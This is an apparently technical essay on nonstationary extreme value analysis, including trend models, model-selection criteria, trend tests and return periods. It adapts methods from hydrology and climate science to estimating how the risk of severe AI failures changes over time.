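Shin and colleagues then applied the methods to 54 years of peak flows in a Welsh river at Trehafod. The new method estimated that the scale parameter grew by about 7% over the record, maximum likelihood estimated about 50%, and an older method based on weighted least squares estimated that it more than doubled. The three estimates of the 50-year return level at the end of the record were still fairly close, at 254, 269 and 298 cubic metres per second. When the team extended the trends to 200 years from the start of the record, the levels that the river should exceed once in that time were 423, 631 and 1,472 cubic metres per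 second. Different methods fitted to the same data can therefore give similar estimates for today but very different forecasts.

### Peaks over a threshold when the rate changes

Peaks over threshold separates two questions that the GEV model combines: how often inputs pass a high threshold u, and by how much.

For the first, the usual model is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a rate that can change. If λ(t) is the expected number of exceedances in week t, a simple version is

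log λ(t) = log(exposure in week t) + α + βt

The developer can count exposure directly, so the fit only has to estimate how the share of inputs above the threshold is changing. The excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution with a constant shape and a scale s(t) that can have its own trend:

log s(t) = γ + δt

The probability that at least one score exceeds some higher level x in week t is then

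1 − exp{ −λ(t) × [1 + ξ(x − u)/s(t)]^(−1/ξ) }

Suppose ten inputs a week pass the threshold, the excesses have a scale of 1 and a shape of zero, and a severe failure lies 8 units above the threshold. The expected number of severe failures is 10 × exp(−8), or 0.0034 a week. If traffic triples, this number rises to 0.010. If the scale rises by 25% instead, the number rises to 0.017. If both happen, it rises to 0.050, about 15 times the original figure. A developer who tracked only the number of inputs above the threshold would miss the change in scale.

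The Poisson model needs an adjustment if high scores arrive in clusters. The *evgam* package (Youngman, 2020) estimates the amount of clustering but assumes it is constant. That assumption could fail for an AI service if users start sharing attacks more widely.

The package also offers a combined version, which uses the exceedances to estimate the GEV parameters directly.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

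A fixed threshold is easy to interpret, but it may not stay extreme. If scores drift upwards, ordinary inputs begin to exceed it and the generalized Pareto approximation gets worse. If they drift downwards, few inputs exceed it and the analyst has little data to fit the model.

A moving threshold follows a chosen percentile, such as the score that 95% of a given week's inputs fall below. Analysts estimate it by quantile regression, which fits a line or curve by penalizing errors above and below it unequally. For the 95th percentile, a score one unit above the line is penalized 19 times as heavily as a score one unit below it, so about 5% of the scores end up above the line. *A generalized framework for process-informed nonstationary extreme value analysis* (Ragno, AghaKouchak and colleagues, 2019) presents ProNEVA, software that lets users choose between a constant threshold and a straight-line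 one.

A moving threshold is designed to keep the share of inputs above it roughly constant, so much of the drift appears in the threshold itself. But the score at which a severe failure occurs stays fixed. If that score is 20 and the threshold rises from 12 to 14, the excess needed for a severe failure falls from 8 to 6. An analyst who looked only at the number and size of the excesses could conclude that nothing had changed.

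### Smooth curves

Risk may rise quickly after a new tool arrives and then level off, which a straight line can't represent. A generalized additive model replaces the line with a smooth curve built from many simple pieces:

location in week t = β₀ + β₁b₁(t) + β₂b₂(t) + …

where b₁(t), b₂(t) and so on are fixed bump-shaped or wave-shaped functions. With enough pieces, the curve could follow every random fluctuation, so the fit subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood that grows as the curve gets rougher. Youngman's package estimates the strength of the penalty from the data. The log scale and the shape can have curves too.

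*Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (Raillard, Poppeschi and colleagues, 2026) uses this package to study monthly maximum wave heights at six planned or potential wind farm areas off France. Monthly maxima provide 12 times as many values as annual ones, but winter and summer months have different distributions. The team therefore fitted a smooth surface over month and year to both the location and the log scale, so that the seasonal pattern could change over the decades, and kept the shape constant.

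The curves captured a pattern in one climate model that a straight line would have missed, and stayed nearly flat for another model whose seasons hardly changed. A flexible fit can also follow an error in the data. One climate model had a large seasonal shift under low emissions that no known physical mechanism explains. The team kept it because the study was mainly about the method, but suggested that a precise assessment should perhaps leave it out.

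The same approach could separate a weekly cycle in AI use from a longer trend by fitting a surface over weekday and date to daily maxima. It would be much less useful for forecasting. The trend's direction beyond the last observation depends heavily on the final stretch of data, so a few unusual weeks can reverse the forecast.

### Removing the trend before fitting

Mentaschi, Vousdoukas and colleagues (2016), in *The transformed-stationary approach*, separate the estimation of the trend from the extreme value analysis. They subtract a running mean T(t) from each value y(t) and divide by a running standard deviation S(t):

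x(t) = [y(t) − T(t)] / S(t)

They check that the transformed series looks stationary, fit an ordinary GEV distribution to its maxima, and then reverse the transformation. If the fit has location m and scale k, the distribution for time t has location T(t) + m × S(t), scale k × S(t) and the same shape.

The final fit has only three parameters, and the analyst can check each stage separately. The method estimates the trend from the whole series instead of the few extreme values. Mentaschi and colleagues applied it to wave heights, water levels and river flows, and obtained results comparable to those from fitting the trend and the extremes together. Another simple option is to divide the record into short, nearly stationary periods and fit each one separately, but each fit has less data for estimating rare events.

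The main risk of using this method for AI is that it assumes the extremes change along with the ordinary values. This may be reasonable for waves, but a rare, dangerous kind of AI request can become much more common while the average risk score hardly changes. The transformation would leave that shift in the data, and the stationary fit would average over it.

Mentaschi and colleagues recommend testing whether the asymmetry and tail weight of the transformed series stay roughly constant, but those tests could miss a group that makes up only 0.1% of the traffic. Their method also allows measures of spread other than the standard deviation, so a developer could use the gap between two high percentiles, which is closer to the extremes that matter. But even the 99.9th percentile would respond only slowly to a group that small.

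### Time or a cause as the covariate

All the trends so far use time as the covariate. Time is always available, and the analyst can extend the trend as far as needed. But time doesn't cause failures, so nothing in the model indicates when the trend will stop.

Ragno and colleagues encourage using physical causes where there is evidence for them, such as urbanization for river flow and carbon dioxide for temperature. They also review objections to fitted trends. Matalas argued that an apparent trend in a short record may be part of a slow oscillation. Luke and colleagues concluded that a model with constant parameters is preferable for predicting river flow, because it avoids extrapolating a trend too far. They recommend updating the constant model to reflect any known change in the river basin.

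A model can include both time and a cause as covariates. Shin and colleagues fitted 86 annual maximum sea levels recorded at Fremantle, Western Australia, between 1897 and 1989. The location parameter rose by about 2 millimetres (standard error 0.6) a year and by 64 millimetres (standard error 21) for each unit of the Southern Oscillation Index, a measure of air pressure linked to El Niño. The model with both covariates performed best in cross-validation, which tests each model on data left out of the fit. But forecasting with it requires future values of the index, which nobody can predict decades ahead.

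The share of agentic work in AI traffic has the same drawback. Suppose that share is now 10%, and the location parameter rises by half the scale parameter for every ten percentage points the share gains. The table shows the factor by which the probability of a severe failure would increase at three future shares, assuming an exponential tail.

| Future agentic share | Rise in location, in scale units | Failure probability multiplied by |
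| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 7.4 |

If the three futures are equally likely, the expected multiplier is 3.8. Using the average share of about 32% would give only 3.0, because the probability rises faster than the share. The developer should therefore calculate the risk for each possible future and then average the results.

It can also be hard to separate the effect of a cause from the effect of time. If agentic share has risen steadily throughout the record, it and time are nearly interchangeable as covariates. A correlation of 0.95 between them makes the standard error of each effect about three times as large as if they were uncorrelated. The model may still describe the past well, but its forecast depends on how the fit happened to divide the trend between them. Data from several products or countries, where agentic use grew at different times,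 would help separate the two effects.

A covariate can also be a proxy for another variable. The first people to adopt agentic tools may be experienced programmers, while later users may give the agent more access and check its work less. The risk at a 30% share would then be higher than an estimate based on the early data.

### Step changes at model releases

A new model can change the risk overnight. Williams and colleagues found that the largest changes in misbehaviour rates came with a change of model, so a straight line through several releases is often the wrong description. The developer knows the release dates and can add a step for each one:

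location in week t = a + bt + (step 1, from release 1 onwards) + (step 2, from release 2 onwards) + …

Suppose the risk is constant except that a safer model is introduced at the midpoint of a 40-week record, lowering the location parameter by one scale unit. A straight line fitted by least squares would show a steady decline instead of a single drop. Extended to week 80, the line would put the location 2.7 units below its starting point, when it is really still only 1 unit below. With an exponential tail, the forecast probability of a severe failure would be too low by a factor of almost six.

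Each step adds a parameter, and a recent release may have only a few weeks of data. One remedy is to treat the steps as draws from a common distribution, so that earlier releases help estimate the latest step and give a range for the next. That range is a poor guide if the next model has much greater abilities or new tools. A release may also change the scale, or alter the risk for agentic work but not for chat. Five or six past releases are too few to estimate all of these effects well.

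### An application to temperature and wind

Leach, Ewans and Jonathan (2025), in *Changes over time in the 100-year return value of climate model variables*, applied a time-varying GEV model to the output of seven global climate models. Each simulated run provided 86 annual maxima, from 2015 to 2100. They let the location, scale and shape parameters change linearly over time, fitted the model by Bayesian methods and drew 10,000 parameter sets for each run. They used these to calculate how the 100-year return level would change between 2025 and 2125.

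The table gives the average change for the highest value anywhere on Earth, with the probability of an increase in brackets. It combines the runs and weights every climate model equally.

| Emissions scenario | Near-surface air temperature | Daily maximum wind speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | +2.0 °C (75%) | −1.7 m/s (33%) |
| Intermediate | +4.1 °C (97%) | −0.2 m/s (44%) |
| High | +9.3 °C (nearly 100%) | +1.5 m/s (63%) |

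Temperature extremes clearly increased under the two higher emissions scenarios. The increase came from the location parameter, and there was little evidence that the scale or shape had changed. For wind, the choice of scenario explained only about 9% of the variation in the estimates. Even with 86 maxima per run and several runs per scenario, the team could not establish whether the 100-year wind speed would rise or fall.

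The probabilities depend on strong assumptions. Some climate models share components, so they are not fully independent sources of evidence. In at least one of them, the highest temperatures levelled off under low emissions, but the fitted line keeps rising to 2125.

In an AI version, the highest risk score in a week would replace the highest temperature in a year, and 86 weeks of logs would replace 86 simulated years. Forecasts of traffic and agentic share would replace the emissions scenarios. Repeated samples of conversations could replace repeated runs, and different risk scores or judges could replace different climate models.

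Leach and colleagues fitted their trends to simulations that ran to 2100, so they extrapolated by only 25 years. An AI developer would be in a weaker position, because its logs end today and 86 weeks of them would probably span several model releases.

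## Choosing between constant and time-varying models

A developer with 40 weekly maxima can fit a GEV distribution with either a constant location or a location that follows a trend. If the risk is drifting, the constant model is biased, because fitting it assumes that old weeks still describe the present. The trend model can follow the drift, but it has one more parameter to estimate, and any error in the estimated slope causes a larger forecast error with each week of extrapolation.

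### When the wrong model forecasts better

The simulations by Shin and colleagues show how large both errors can be. The table gives the average and spread of the errors for a shape of zero, where the true 100-year level was 28.6.

| Fit | Average error | Spread of the estimates | Root mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | −10.5 | 5.3 | 11.8 |
| Trend, by maximum likelihood | +1.1 | 15.3 | 15.4 |
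| Trend, by the new L-moment method | −1.1 | 10.7 | 10.8 |

The constant model had a smaller total error than the maximum likelihood trend model for seven of the nine shapes in the study, partly because the team fitted the constant model with L-moments.

The trend model performs better with longer records. In another set of simulations, only the location parameter changed, at the same rate per step throughout. With 25 values and a shape parameter of zero, the error was 4.4 for the constant model and 4.6 for the trend model fitted by maximum likelihood. With 50 values, the errors were 6.1 and 3.5. Over the longer record, the location had moved twice as far and the slope was easier to estimate.

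The trend model estimates the location more accurately on average than the constant model if the true slope is larger than the standard error of its estimate. At h weeks from the middle of the record, the constant model's error is the true slope times h, and the trend model's typical error is the standard error of the slope times h. Because h cancels, the result holds for any forecast length, provided the trend is a straight line and continues.

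With 40 weekly maxima and a shape of zero, the estimated rise in the location from the first week to the last has a standard error of about half a scale unit. A developer would forecast the location better by ignoring any drift smaller than this, although a drift of half a scale unit raises the probability of a severe failure by about 70%. This rule also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, which a developer worried about severe failures may not accept.

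### What each criterion measures

The developer doesn't know the true slope, so the choice has to rest on how well each model fits. Adding a trend can only raise the maximized log-likelihood, ℓ. The likelihood-ratio test checks whether it has risen by more than chance would usually produce if there were no trend:

D = 2 × (ℓ of the trend model − ℓ of the constant model)

In long records with no trend, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. With one extra parameter, D exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The test applies only if the simpler model is a special case of the other. Here, setting the slope to zero turns the time-varying model into the constant one.

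The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates which model would better predict new data from the same process. For a model with k parameters,

AIC = −2ℓ + 2k

and the lower value is better. The penalty is there because a model always fits the data that determined its parameters better than it fits new data. AIC switches to the trend model when D passes 2. That is also the average value of D when the true slope equals its standard error, so the criterion agrees with the break-even rule above.

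In a record of n values, AIC is too lenient towards complicated models if n is small. The corrected version is

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

A common guideline is to use AICc whenever n is less than 40 times the number of parameters in the largest model. For a GEV distribution with one trend, that means any record shorter than 160 values.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates which model is more probable, given the data, if both were equally plausible beforehand:

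BIC = −2ℓ + k log n

Its penalty per parameter grows with the length of the record and is larger than AIC's for any record of eight values or more.

Cross-validation directly measures how well each model predicts by fitting it to part of the data and scoring it on the rest. *Non-stationarities in extreme hourly precipitation over the Piave Basin, northern Italy* divided its region into four spatial clusters and left out each in turn. The researchers began with a simple model and added terms step by step. They compared the candidates by the log-likelihood of the omitted data and by the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the gap between the forecast distribution and the observed value. An AI developer could likewise leave out one product or country at a time.

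To test forecasting, the developer has to leave out the latest weeks. If the developer removes weeks at random, most of them still have neighbours on both sides in the data used to fit the model, so the exercise mainly tests how well the model fills gaps.

### A case where the criteria disagree

Suppose the constant model has a log-likelihood of −120.0 with three parameters, and adding a trend in location raises it to −118.4 with four. D is then 3.2. The last two columns show how large D must be for the trend model to be selected, and how often, according to large-sample theory, it would be selected in records with no trend.

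| Criterion | Constant | Trend | D needed | False trends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIC | 246.0 | **244.8** | 2.0 | 16% |
| AICc | 246.7 | **245.9** | 2.5 | 12% |
| BIC | **251.1** | 251.6 | 3.7 | 5.5% |
| Likelihood-ratio test at 5% | **kept** | p = 0.07 | 3.8 | 5% |

AIC and AICc select the trend, while BIC and the likelihood-ratio test keep the constant model. All four use the same value of D and differ only in how much improvement they require to justify another parameter. A developer who sees the results before choosing a criterion is therefore in effect choosing the model directly.

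The choice of model has a large effect on the forecast. If the shape is zero, a D of 3.2 corresponds to a rise of nearly one scale unit over the 40 weeks. The probability of a severe failure in week 80 would then be about 4.3 times as high under the trend model as under the constant model. Uncertainty in the slope alone gives this ratio a 95% interval of 0.9 to 21.

The slope estimate is consistent with both a slight fall in the location parameter and a rise of two scale units, which would have made severe failures about seven times as likely by the end of the record. The p-value of 0.07 is therefore not evidence that the risk is stable.

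Trying more covariates also raises the chance that AIC will favor one with no real effect. If a developer tries five unrelated covariates, none with a real effect, AIC will rate at least one above the constant model about 57% of the time. Choosing a short list before looking at the data reduces this problem.

Shin and colleagues propose another criterion for models fitted with L-moments, since those fits don't maximize the likelihood. They fit each model to four fifths of the data and apply their Gumbel transformation to the remaining fifth. The score measures how far four L-moment summaries of the transformed values are from those of a standard Gumbel distribution, adjusted for each summary's chance variation. They choose the model with the lowest score. They repeated the procedure 20 times with different random splits.

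For the sea levels at Fremantle, the scores were 16.70 for a constant model, 16.43 with the Southern Oscillation Index, 15.95 with time and 15.54 with both. The criterion therefore favours the model with both, which Coles had also chosen using likelihood-ratio tests. This agreement is reassuring, but it comes from one record, and the study has no simulations of how often the criterion selects the right model.

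### Trend tests

An analyst can also look for a trend without choosing a distribution. The Mann–Kendall test compares every pair of values and counts how often the later one is higher:

S = (number of pairs that rise) − (number of pairs that fall)

The Mann-Kendall statistic S is the number of pairs of observations that rise from the earlier to the later value, minus the number that fall. If n observations have no trend, S has a mean of zero and a variance of n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18. Forty weekly maxima form 780 pairs, and at least 475 of them (61%) must rise for an upward trend to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

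The test uses only the order of the values, so one enormous score counts no more than any other weekly high. The test also works for a curved trend that always moves in the same direction. Analysts often estimate the size of the trend with Sen's slope, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of values.

Tied values add nothing to S, which is a problem when the scores come from a judge that returns only five possible values. On a busy service, nearly every weekly maximum could be the top score. The test is also poor at detecting a change in scale. If the scale grows by 25% while the location stays the same, the chance that a later maximum exceeds an earlier one rises only slightly, but severe failures can become many times more likely.

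Trend tests raise too many false alarms when neighbouring values are positively correlated. Suppose each weekly maximum has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, perhaps because a popular attack circulates for several weeks. In a long record with no trend, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time would then do so about a quarter of the time. Analysts can check for this correlation and remove it before testing for a trend.

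### Change-point tests

A single jump calls for a different kind of test. The Pettitt test tries every possible date for a change and compares each value before that date with each value after it. For a split after week t, it calculates

U = (pairs in which the later value is higher) − (pairs in which it is lower)

and takes the largest absolute value of U over all dates. CUSUM tests instead add up the deviations from the average week by week. If the level changes, the running total drifts steadily away from zero and then back.

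With 40 values, the usual approximation requires U to exceed about 200 for significance at the 5% level. A change after week 20 gives 400 pairs to compare, and the later value must be higher in about three quarters of them. A change after week 35 gives only 175 pairs, so it could not reach the threshold even if all five remaining weeks were worse than any of the first 35.

The test is this weak near the end of the record because it has to allow for every possible change date. If the developer knew beforehand that a new model arrived after week 35, a rank test on that one date would be enough. The probability that the five highest values all fall in the last five weeks by chance is about 1 in 660,000.

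### How often the tests find a real trend

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a trend that exists. Totaro, Gioia and Iacobellis (2020) measured power on simulated records of 30, 50 and 70 values in *Numerical investigation on the power of parametric and nonparametric tests*. They drew the records from generalized extreme value (GEV) distributions, varying the scale parameter, the shape parameter and a linear trend in the location parameter. They generated 2,000 records for each combination that included a trend and treated 80% as the minimum acceptable power.

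All the tests reliably detected strong trends in most settings, but power fell well below 80% for a wide range of weaker trends, especially in short records. Heavy tails reduced power further, and with a shape parameter of 0.4, the power of the Mann–Kendall test was almost always below 50%. In heavy-tailed records of 30 values, every test had low power across the full range of trends, including some that shifted the location parameter by 1.5 to 3 scale units.

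Totaro and colleagues also generated 10,000 records without a trend for each setting, to see how often each method would find one anyway.

| Method | False trends expected | False trends found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mann–Kendall test | 5% | 4.4% to 5.4% |
| Likelihood-ratio test | 5% | about 6% to 11.5% |
| Choosing the lower AIC | 16% in long records | 17% to 26% |

The likelihood-ratio test gave false alarms most often in records of 30 values with a bounded tail, because the chi-squared approximation is poor there. These extra false alarms partly explain the test's apparent advantage in power.

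The analyst can correct this by simulating the threshold instead of taking it from theory. This means generating thousands of records of the same length from the fitted constant model, fitting both models to each, and finding the value of D that only 5% of them exceed. To estimate power, the analyst adds a trend to the simulated records and counts how often D exceeds that threshold. Totaro and colleagues applied such a correction to an AIC-based test, which then had a false alarm rate close to 5% and more power than Mann–Kendall in heavy-tailed records. But the simulation depends on the fitted shape parameter, which is hard to estimate from a short record. Their study also covered only straight-line trends in location, so its power results don't cover change-point tests or trends in scale.

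Large-sample theory gives rough power estimates for the 40 weekly maxima in the example. If the location rises by one scale unit in total, the likelihood-ratio test detects the rise slightly less than half the time, and AIC selects the trend about two thirds of the time. The test needs about 90 weeks of data to reach 80% power for the same rise.

A test with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate has a 20% chance of missing a real trend, four times its chance of detecting a false one. Totaro and colleagues think the two risks should be equal when choosing a model of extreme floods, and note that some medical studies have used a power of 99.9%. They quote the hydrologist Richard Vogel and his colleagues, who argue that being underprepared is often much worse for society than being overprepared. The same argument applies to severe AI failures.

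### The dispute over stationarity

Hydrologists have argued for years about whether constant or time-varying models should be the default. In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) defend their 2008 claim that human-caused climate change is altering rainfall and river flow so widely that planners can no longer assume an unchanging distribution.

*Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* (Matalas, 2012) questioned whether stationarity was dead or had even lost its primary place. In *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) agreed that the climate is changing but defended stationary models. They had pointed out in earlier papers that a changing model has more parameters and therefore less certain estimates. When there were no credible predictions of the future, they preferred a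 stationary model with wider uncertainty. Some critics also warned that slow oscillations can look like trends in short records.

Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, made the most detailed practical case against fitting trends to records alone. They reexamined three published examples from American rivers (Little Sugar Creek, the Red River of the North and Assunpink Creek) and added confidence intervals to the estimates. They concluded that choosing a model's form from the data alone adds uncertainty. The resulting forecast may be no more credible than one from a constant model, and a badly chosen form can give physically inconsistent results.

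An engineer who uses a trend model to design a bridge for 50 years has to assume that the fitted trend will hold for all 50. Serinaldi and Kilsby accept that assumption only if a well-defined mechanism is behind the change. Otherwise they recommend a constant model with an uncertainty range that allows for slow natural swings.

Milly and colleagues concede that extra parameters increase the uncertainty, and say they never meant trends to be estimated from the historical record alone. They want estimates that combine climate theory, models, data and expert opinion. But they object to ignoring a change merely because its size is uncertain. Physics gives good reason to expect the water cycle to change even where the records are too noisy to show it, so a planner who waits for a statistically significant result may wait too long.

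They also argue that a stationary model with wider future uncertainty isn't stationary, because its distribution is wider for the future than for the past. This dispute is partly about words, since the extra width could represent the analyst's ignorance and not a change in the river.

Both sides therefore want a mechanism before they trust a trend. They disagree about what to do when the mechanism is well established but its local effect is uncertain. Serinaldi and Kilsby have the stronger case when a trend was found only by searching the data, especially given the false-trend rates in simulations. If there is independent evidence of a change, Milly and colleagues are more convincing, because a low-power test can easily miss a real change. However, they don't claim to have found a replacement for the stationary model.

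### Averaging models and showing them side by side

An analyst who can't choose between models can keep several and weight them. With AICc, each model's weight is proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between its score and the best one. In the example, the constant model gets 41% and the trend model 59%. BIC reverses the order, giving the constant model 56% and the trend model 44%. Full Bayesian averaging weights each model by its probability given the data. *Flexible extreme thresholds through generalised Bayesian model averaging* (2025) applies the technique to choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis.

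Suppose the constant model gives a 0.10% chance of a severe failure in any week, and the trend model gives a 0.43% chance in week 80. Averaging the two models for that week gives 0.29% with AICc weights and 0.24% with BIC weights, so the choice of criterion matters much less than it does when the analyst has to pick one model.

But these weights depend only on the record, and models that fit the record equally well can give different predictions. For example, a model in which the trend stops in week 40 fits the data exactly as well as one in which it continues, so no criterion can separate them.

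| Model | Chance of a severe failure in week 40 | Chance in week 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Trend that stops in week 40 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| Trend that continues | 0.16% | 0.43% |
| Weighted average | 0.14% | 0.22% |

The average in the last row divides the trend's 59% equally between its two versions. If the analyst had treated the versions as separate candidates, the total weight on a trend would have risen to 74%, only because the same fit was counted twice. The split between the versions depends on a judgement about what will happen after week 40.

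An average can also hide disagreement between the models that a decision-maker needs to see. A figure of 0.22% might lead a developer to accept the risk, but the 95% interval for the continuing trend extends to about 2.1%. It is better to report every row with its interval and its assumption about the future. If a release would be acceptable under every model, the developer doesn't need to decide which model is right.

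### What an AI developer knows that a hydrologist doesn't

An AI developer usually has a shorter record than a hydrologist, since one model version may be in use for only a few weeks. With eight weekly maxima and a shape parameter of zero, a likelihood-ratio test would detect a trend 80% of the time only if the trend made severe failures about 20 times as likely within those eight weeks. With 56 daily maxima, an increase of about 3.6 times would be enough, if the days were independent and had no weekly cycle. Both figures rely on large-sample approximations, so they are probably optimistic for such short records.

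On the other hand, the developer often knows what has changed. Traffic is the simplest case. When the shape is zero, traffic growth raises the location by the scale times the logarithm of the growth factor, so the developer can include traffic counts in the model without estimating an extra parameter. In the worked example, 2.6-fold growth in traffic would account for the entire fitted trend. The developer should correct for traffic growth before testing for a trend in the risk per input.

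Release dates are also known, and the Pettitt example shows how much a known date helps. But if a new model, system prompt and tool all arrived in the same week, we can't tell from the record which of them changed the risk.

A developer can measure the effect of a change directly by running the same inputs with and without it. Hydrologists cannot do this for climate change because, as Milly and colleagues point out, they have no other planets to test on. Few of the developer's runs will contain a severe failure, but they can show whether the risk scores have moved. Such a result is better evidence of a change in risk than a low AIC on eight weeks of logs, and it supplies the kind of mechanism that Serinaldi and Kilsby require.

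The simulation studies used artificial records designed to resemble annual rainfall and river data. AI risk scores could have different tails and stronger dependence from week to week, so a developer should repeat the simulations with records that resemble its own logs.

Knowing the cause of a past change can limit how much further it could go, though it doesn't settle how long the change will continue. Suppose the risk has been rising because more users are adopting an agentic tool. The fitted slope could be the same whether 10% or 90% of users already have the tool, but the number using it could still grow tenfold in the first case and by only a ninth in the second.

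## Stating a return period when the probability of failure changes

A fitted trend gives a different failure probability for each future week, but a release decision needs one figure that combines them. When the weekly probability is a constant p, the return period 1/p is the average number of weeks until the first failure. It is also the number of weeks in which one failure is expected, and it describes the risk in any single week. When p changes over time, these three quantities have different values.

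Suppose a system has a 1% chance of a severe failure in its first week of use, and this chance grows by 5% a week, reaching 1.05% in week 2 and about 12% in week 52. The measures below come from hydrology, but their arithmetic holds for any event if the weekly probabilities are right and the weeks are independent.

### Return periods and return levels for a single date

The simplest option is to keep the old formula, 1/p, and state the date it applies to. In the example, it gives 100 weeks in the first week and 8.3 weeks in week 52. Each figure is the average wait for a failure if that week's conditions never changed, so neither predicts when the first failure will occur. The result can vary widely with the date. Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, cite earlier work in which the return period of one flood peak could range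 from thousands of years to less than a decade.

Similarly, the effective return level is the threshold that the maximum has a fixed chance of exceeding in one particular week. It comes from putting that week's location and scale into the ordinary return level formula. Suppose a risk score of 20 means a severe failure, the weekly maxima have a shape of zero and a scale of 1, and the location starts at 15.4 and rises by 0.049 a week. The chance of exceeding 20 then starts at 1% and grows by close to 5% a week, as in the example. The effective return level for a 1% chance rises from 20 in the first week to 22.5 in week 52.

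An engineer can use a rising return level to decide how much to raise a sea wall, but an AI developer usually can't change the score at which a failure becomes severe, so the probability of exceeding that score matters more than the return level.

### The expected waiting time

To get a real waiting time, the developer has to use all the future probabilities together. The hydrologists Salas and Obeysekera set out the standard method in 2014. The first failure falls in week x only if every earlier week passes without one:

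P(first failure in week x) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₓ₋₁) × pₓ

The expected waiting time is the average of x under these probabilities. An equivalent sum is easier to calculate:

expected wait = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

The terms are the chances that the system is still free of failures after 0 weeks, 1 week, 2 weeks and so on. A wait of exactly three weeks for the first failure contributes to the first three terms, so the sum of the terms is the average wait. If p is constant, the sum is 1/p.

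In the example, the return period is about 31 weeks, less than a third of the 100 weeks that the stationary formula gives. If the growth continued, the probability would pass 100% in week 96, which is impossible, but this hardly affects the answer because the system would almost certainly fail before then.

The expected wait would change more if the growth ended earlier. If the weekly probability stopped rising after week 20 and stayed at 2.5%, the expected wait would be 46 weeks.

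### The time until one failure is expected

The developer can instead add up the weekly probabilities and find the week in which the total reaches one:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = 1

This also gives 1/p when the probability is constant. In the example, the total after n weeks is 0.2 × (1.05ⁿ − 1), which reaches one during week 37 (n ≈ 36.7). The chance of no failure by the end of that week is still 36%.

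The total counts failing weeks. If every failure does separate harm, the developer should add up expected numbers of failures instead.

### When the probability falls

Now suppose the weekly probability of failure starts at 1% and falls by 5% of its current value each week, perhaps because the developer keeps repairing weaknesses. The probabilities for all future weeks add up to only 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so there is no week by which one failure is expected.

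The chance that the failure ever occurs is about 18%. In the other 82% of cases it never occurs, so the expected waiting time is infinite. A reader could easily take an infinite return period to mean that the system is safe, despite the 18% chance of a severe failure. If the failure occurs, it comes after about 19 weeks on average.

The average wait for a failure can be infinite even when the failure is certain to happen eventually. For example, if the probability of failure in week t is 0.5/(t + 49), it starts at 1% and falls slowly enough that the failure is still certain, but very long waits are common enough to make the average infinite.

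A real probability is also unlikely to keep falling towards zero, and the expected wait depends heavily on where it stops. If the 5% weekly fall ends at a floor of 0.1%, the expected wait is about 875 weeks, compared with about 8,300 weeks for a floor of 0.01%. The chance of a failure in the first 52 weeks is 17% with either floor or with none. A developer can't tell from a year of logs which floor is right, but doesn't need to know this to estimate the risk in the first year.

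### The probability over a service period

The 17% comes from the last of the measures, the probability of at least one failure in a stated number of weeks:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one failure during the service period depends only on the weekly probabilities within that period. In the example where the weekly probability grows, the probability of at least one failure over 52 weeks is 91%, compared with 41% if the weekly probability had stayed at 1%.

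If failing weeks tend to come together, the true chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives.

Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, turn this calculation round. They choose an acceptable probability for the whole period, for example 5%, and find the level that the highest value in that period has only that chance of exceeding. If Gₜ(z) is the probability that the maximum in week t is at most z, the design life level is the z that solves

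G₁(z) × G₂(z) × … × Gₙ(z) = 1 − 0.05

When the shape is zero and the scale σ is constant, the solution is

z = σ × { log[exp(μ₁/σ) + … + exp(μₙ/σ)] − log[−log(0.95)] }

where μₜ is the location in week t. The weeks with the highest locations dominate the sum inside the logarithm, so the level reflects the worst part of the period more than its average.

The table applies this to the risk scores in the example, where a score of 20 is a severe failure. The last column gives the factor by which the developer would have to cut the expected number of severe scores to reduce the chance of a failure over 52 weeks to 5%.

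| Weekly probability, starting at 1% | Chance of a failure in 52 weeks | 5% design life level | Reduction needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls by 5% a week | 17% | 21.3 | 3.6-fold |
| Stays the same | 41% | 22.3 | 10-fold |
| Grows by 5% a week | 91% | 23.8 | 46-fold |

The reduction may be the more useful output for AI because it gives safeguards a target. But in the growing case, the level is 3.8 scale units above the failure score, so it depends heavily on the fitted tail. With a heavier tail, lowering every score by 3.8 scale units would reduce severe failures by a factor of less than 46.

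*Design Life Level* argues that the basic information for a design should include how long it is meant to last. For an AI model, the developer can use the time until it plans to replace the model or repeat the safety assessment, since software has no obvious equivalent of a bridge's 50-year design life.

### Langbein's formula and continuous time

All the measures so far divide time into weeks. Logs also record the exact time of each failure, so a developer might calculate the average gap between failures, which hydrologists call the average recurrence interval (ARI). Langbein's formula, published in 1949, links this interval to the return period T:

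1/T = 1 − exp(−1/ARI)

If failures occur independently at a constant rate, their number in a week follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1/ARI. The chance of a week with no failures is then exp(−1/ARI), and the right-hand side of the formula is the chance of a week with at least one.

The ARI and the return period differ most for frequent failures. If failures occur twice a week on average, the ARI is half a week, but the return period is 1.16 weeks. For an ARI of 10 weeks, the return period is 10.5 weeks, and the difference stays at about half a week for rarer failures.

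Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025), in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, extended the formula to a changing rate. They replace T with the expected waiting time of Salas and Obeysekera, and the ARI with the expected wait in continuous time:

ARI = ∫ exp[−Λ(w)] dw, from w = 0 to infinity

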